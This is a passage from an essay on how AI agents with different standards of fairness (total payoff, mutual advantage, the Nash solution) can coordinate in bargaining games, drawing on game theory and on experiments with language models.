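This seems to be the right policy for Row when it doesn't know what Column wants. If Column values the total, Row's cooperation lowers it by 1, but if Column seeks mutual advantage, Row's defection leaves Column with 0 when it expected 2. Row also has a reason to cooperate if it cares only about the total and expects to meet Column again. Defecting raises the total by 1 in this round, but if Column responds by defecting, the total in each later round is at most 3 instead of 4, so one round of retaliation cancels the gain.

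Such retaliation could easily escalate. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) argues that what one agent considers fair another may consider exploitation, even if both can see all the payoffs. Baumann recommends that agents keep their punishments proportionate and look for partial cooperation, instead of permanently cutting off a partner after one apparent defection. His proposals are plausible, but he doesn't test them with agents that have different ideas of fairness.

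### Requiring assurance

Under Sugden's schema, a player should do her part only if she has reason to expect her partner to do the same. An agent could follow this rule and play safe when it has no such assurance.

As Column in the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent would defect unless it had good reason to expect cooperation. Defecting would guarantee it at least 1. Defection is also the safe action for Row, but it gives Column 0 if Column cooperates, and it is hard to tell whether Row defected out of caution or greed. If both agents want to cooperate but neither has assurance that the other will, they both defect and get 1 each instead of 2.

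The Three-Project Game has hardly any safe action. Every project can yield a payoff of 0, and the average payoffs that the players can guarantee by randomising are lower than what either would get from any agreement. An agent therefore has little reason to wait for assurance about its partner, because it loses nothing by acting without it.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that paired different language models in four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. A small model usually defected, and every pair that included it collapsed into mutual defection. The larger models protected themselves, as an agent that requires assurance should. But the small model was simply defecting, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would distinguish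 a selfish partner from one that valued the total.

Agents may eventually have better ways than people to give each other assurance, such as showing each other their source code. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that agents based on language models could instead commit to values, covering both the outcomes they care about and the norms they will follow. An agent that committed to mutual advantage would answer Column's question directly. The paper leaves open how to formalise such commitments and how to check that a negotiator is honest. Without that check, a selfish Row could make the same commitment.

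### Asking, or sharing a coin

If the agents can communicate, they could tell each other which definition they use, but in the Three-Project Game, whatever their real views, the first player has a reason to say that it values the total and the second has a reason to say that it values mutual advantage. A statement is more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when the first player proposes Z. But the agents only need to settle on a project, which they can do without knowing each other's values. Once they have settled on one, neither gains by choosing another.

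A shared coin can help the agents settle on an option. They can do better than the obvious compromise of tossing it between X and Z, the best options under the two definitions.

| Agreement | Average payoffs | Total | Mutual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 4 | 14 | 40 |
| Z | 6, 6 | 12 | 60 |
| Fair coin between X and Z | 8, 5 | 13 | 50 |
| Fair coin between X and Y | 6.5, 7 | 13.5 | 65 |

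Under both definitions, a coin toss between X and Y is better than either a toss between X and Z or Z alone. An agent that values the total loses only 0.5 out of 14 by accepting the toss between X and Y, and one that values mutual advantage does better than it would with its favourite single project. Y alone is not the best choice under either definition, but including it in the lottery removes most of the disagreement between them.

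The agents must still keep to the result of the toss, but an agent that recalculates mutual advantage afterwards might not. They also need a rule for setting the coin's odds. Stastny and colleagues point out that in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a fair coin is best by every impartial standard. In their asymmetric version, with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), a fair coin maximises the Nash product but neither the total nor the lowest payoff, so agents with different standards could disagree about using one.

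In the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, neither talking nor flipping a coin makes an agreement binding, because both players still gain by defecting. But asking Row about its goal is useful to Column if Row admits that it values the total. Column can then make an informed choice between accepting 0 and defecting.

Experiments with language models haven't followed this pattern. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that communication consistently improved coordination in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can gain by breaking a promise, but that the models coordinated less well with it in Battle of the Sexes. The researchers ran fewer trials of Battle of the Sexes, and its results varied a lot between models and languages. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that two models will agree on a project just because they can discuss it.

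Results for mixed teams differ between studies. In *GT-HarmBench*, where models play one-off games, pairs of different models score 6 points lower on average than pairs of copies, and most of that loss falls on the most cooperative models. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) put teams of models in a survival game where some tasks needed several agents. Mixed teams made more progress than teams of copies on the basic tasks but did worse on the tasks that required coordination. Communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did.

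*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that different models sometimes negotiate better with each other than with copies of themselves. When their goals conflicted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together achieved 79.8 per cent of the possible joint result, while two copies of Sonnet achieved 63.7 per cent and two copies of GPT-5 Mini achieved 68.2 per cent. The advantage shrank when the agents' goals were more compatible.

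So having a different partner isn't always a handicap. But none of these experiments gave one model the goal of total payoff and another the goal of mutual advantage. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) comes closer. Its agents draw on opposing ethical theories, taken from philosophical texts, and discuss how to allocate resources when no allocation is best by every theory. Stastny and colleagues suggested in 2021 that agents might learn to deliberate about principles in this way. But the agents in the 2026 paper can talk at length, so it can't show what agents should do when they have to choose without talking.

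### A conspicuous default

Agents that can't talk may do best with a definition that others are likely to think of too. Treutlein argues for the Nash solution on these grounds. He considers agents that are too far apart in the universe to ever interact, but that might still reach a compromise if they reason in similar ways.

He first shows why agents need a common standard. Suppose each agent divides its effort between its own goals and another's by maximising a weighted sum of the two agents' payoffs. If the agents use different weights and can adjust their efforts smoothly, the result is inefficient. One agent might be able to trade 1 unit of the first goal for 2 of the second, while the other can trade only 1 for 1. They could then get more of both by shifting their efforts in opposite directions. A common set of weights avoids this waste, but many different sets would work.

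Treutlein thinks agents are most likely to converge on a simple rule with plausible axioms behind it. He finds one axiom especially appealing. If some of the players in an agreement keep their agreed payoffs and the others renegotiate, the others should reach the same agreement as before. Together with efficiency, equal treatment and independence from units, this axiom implies the Nash solution.

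Models of actual bargaining also support the Nash solution. If two agents take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each rejection shrinks the pie by a tenth, the agent that proposes first gets about 53 per cent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that this advantage disappears as the loss from each rejection gets smaller, and the division approaches Nash's.

Treutlein adds that searches for the Nash solution return over ten times as many papers as searches for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. He admits this could be because Nash published first and is more famous, and he describes his argument as an informal judgement about what other agents would find plausible. Fame may be enough reason for agents on Earth to expect each other to use the Nash solution, since a language model and its partner have learned from the same literature. *Differentiable Normative Guidance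 for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) already uses it as the standard for AI negotiators.

People also seem to find it a reasonable compromise. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose between health proposals that would benefit three equally large groups. In one example, the groups could save $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, or $51 each. The first proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). When the sum and the product favored different proposals, people strongly preferred the one with the larger product.

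Such disagreements were uncommon, arising in 0.8 per cent of the possible scenarios when every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, and in about 17 per cent when the researchers drew the numbers at random. The study supports the Nash product over the sum, but not clearly over mutual advantage, since saving $51 each in the example also has the largest mutual advantage. The participants were also judging for other people. The language models the researchers tested had noticeably different preferences, so an AI partner may not use the default that seems natural to people.

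In the Three-Project Game, the Nash solution selects X, as the total-payoff definition does. In the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, if we measure gains from 1 and the players don't randomise, it selects mutual cooperation, as the mutual-advantage definition does. Someone torn between the two definitions might count it in the Nash solution's favour that it agrees with each of them in one game.

Two agents can both adopt the Nash solution and still fail to match if they measure gains from different baselines. The solution selects X if gains are measured from 0, and Z if they are measured from the equilibrium in which both agents choose at random. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that designers of learning agents usually leave this baseline unstated. A useful default rule has to specify it, and for strangers the most obvious choice is probably the payoff from failing to match.

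The agents also need to know how much each outcome is worth to both of them. If the second player got 3.5 from X instead of 4, its ranking of the projects would be the same, but the product for X would fall from 40 to 35, below the 36 for Z, and the default would switch to Z. An agent that slightly misjudges its partner's payoffs could therefore follow the rule correctly but choose the wrong project. The sum is less sensitive in this example because it favours X unless the second player's payoff from X is below 3, but it depends on comparing the players' units. Mutual advantage favours Z unless the second player's payoff from X is above 6. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) develops a different solution for cases in which a mediator learns only which changes each agent would prefer.

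A default also doesn't protect an agent whose partner doesn't share it. If Column uses the Nash solution and cooperates but Row maximises the total, Column still gets 0. Column therefore needs some assurance that Row shares a default before relying on it. An agent in the Three-Project Game has no safe alternative, so it loses little by relying on a default immediately.
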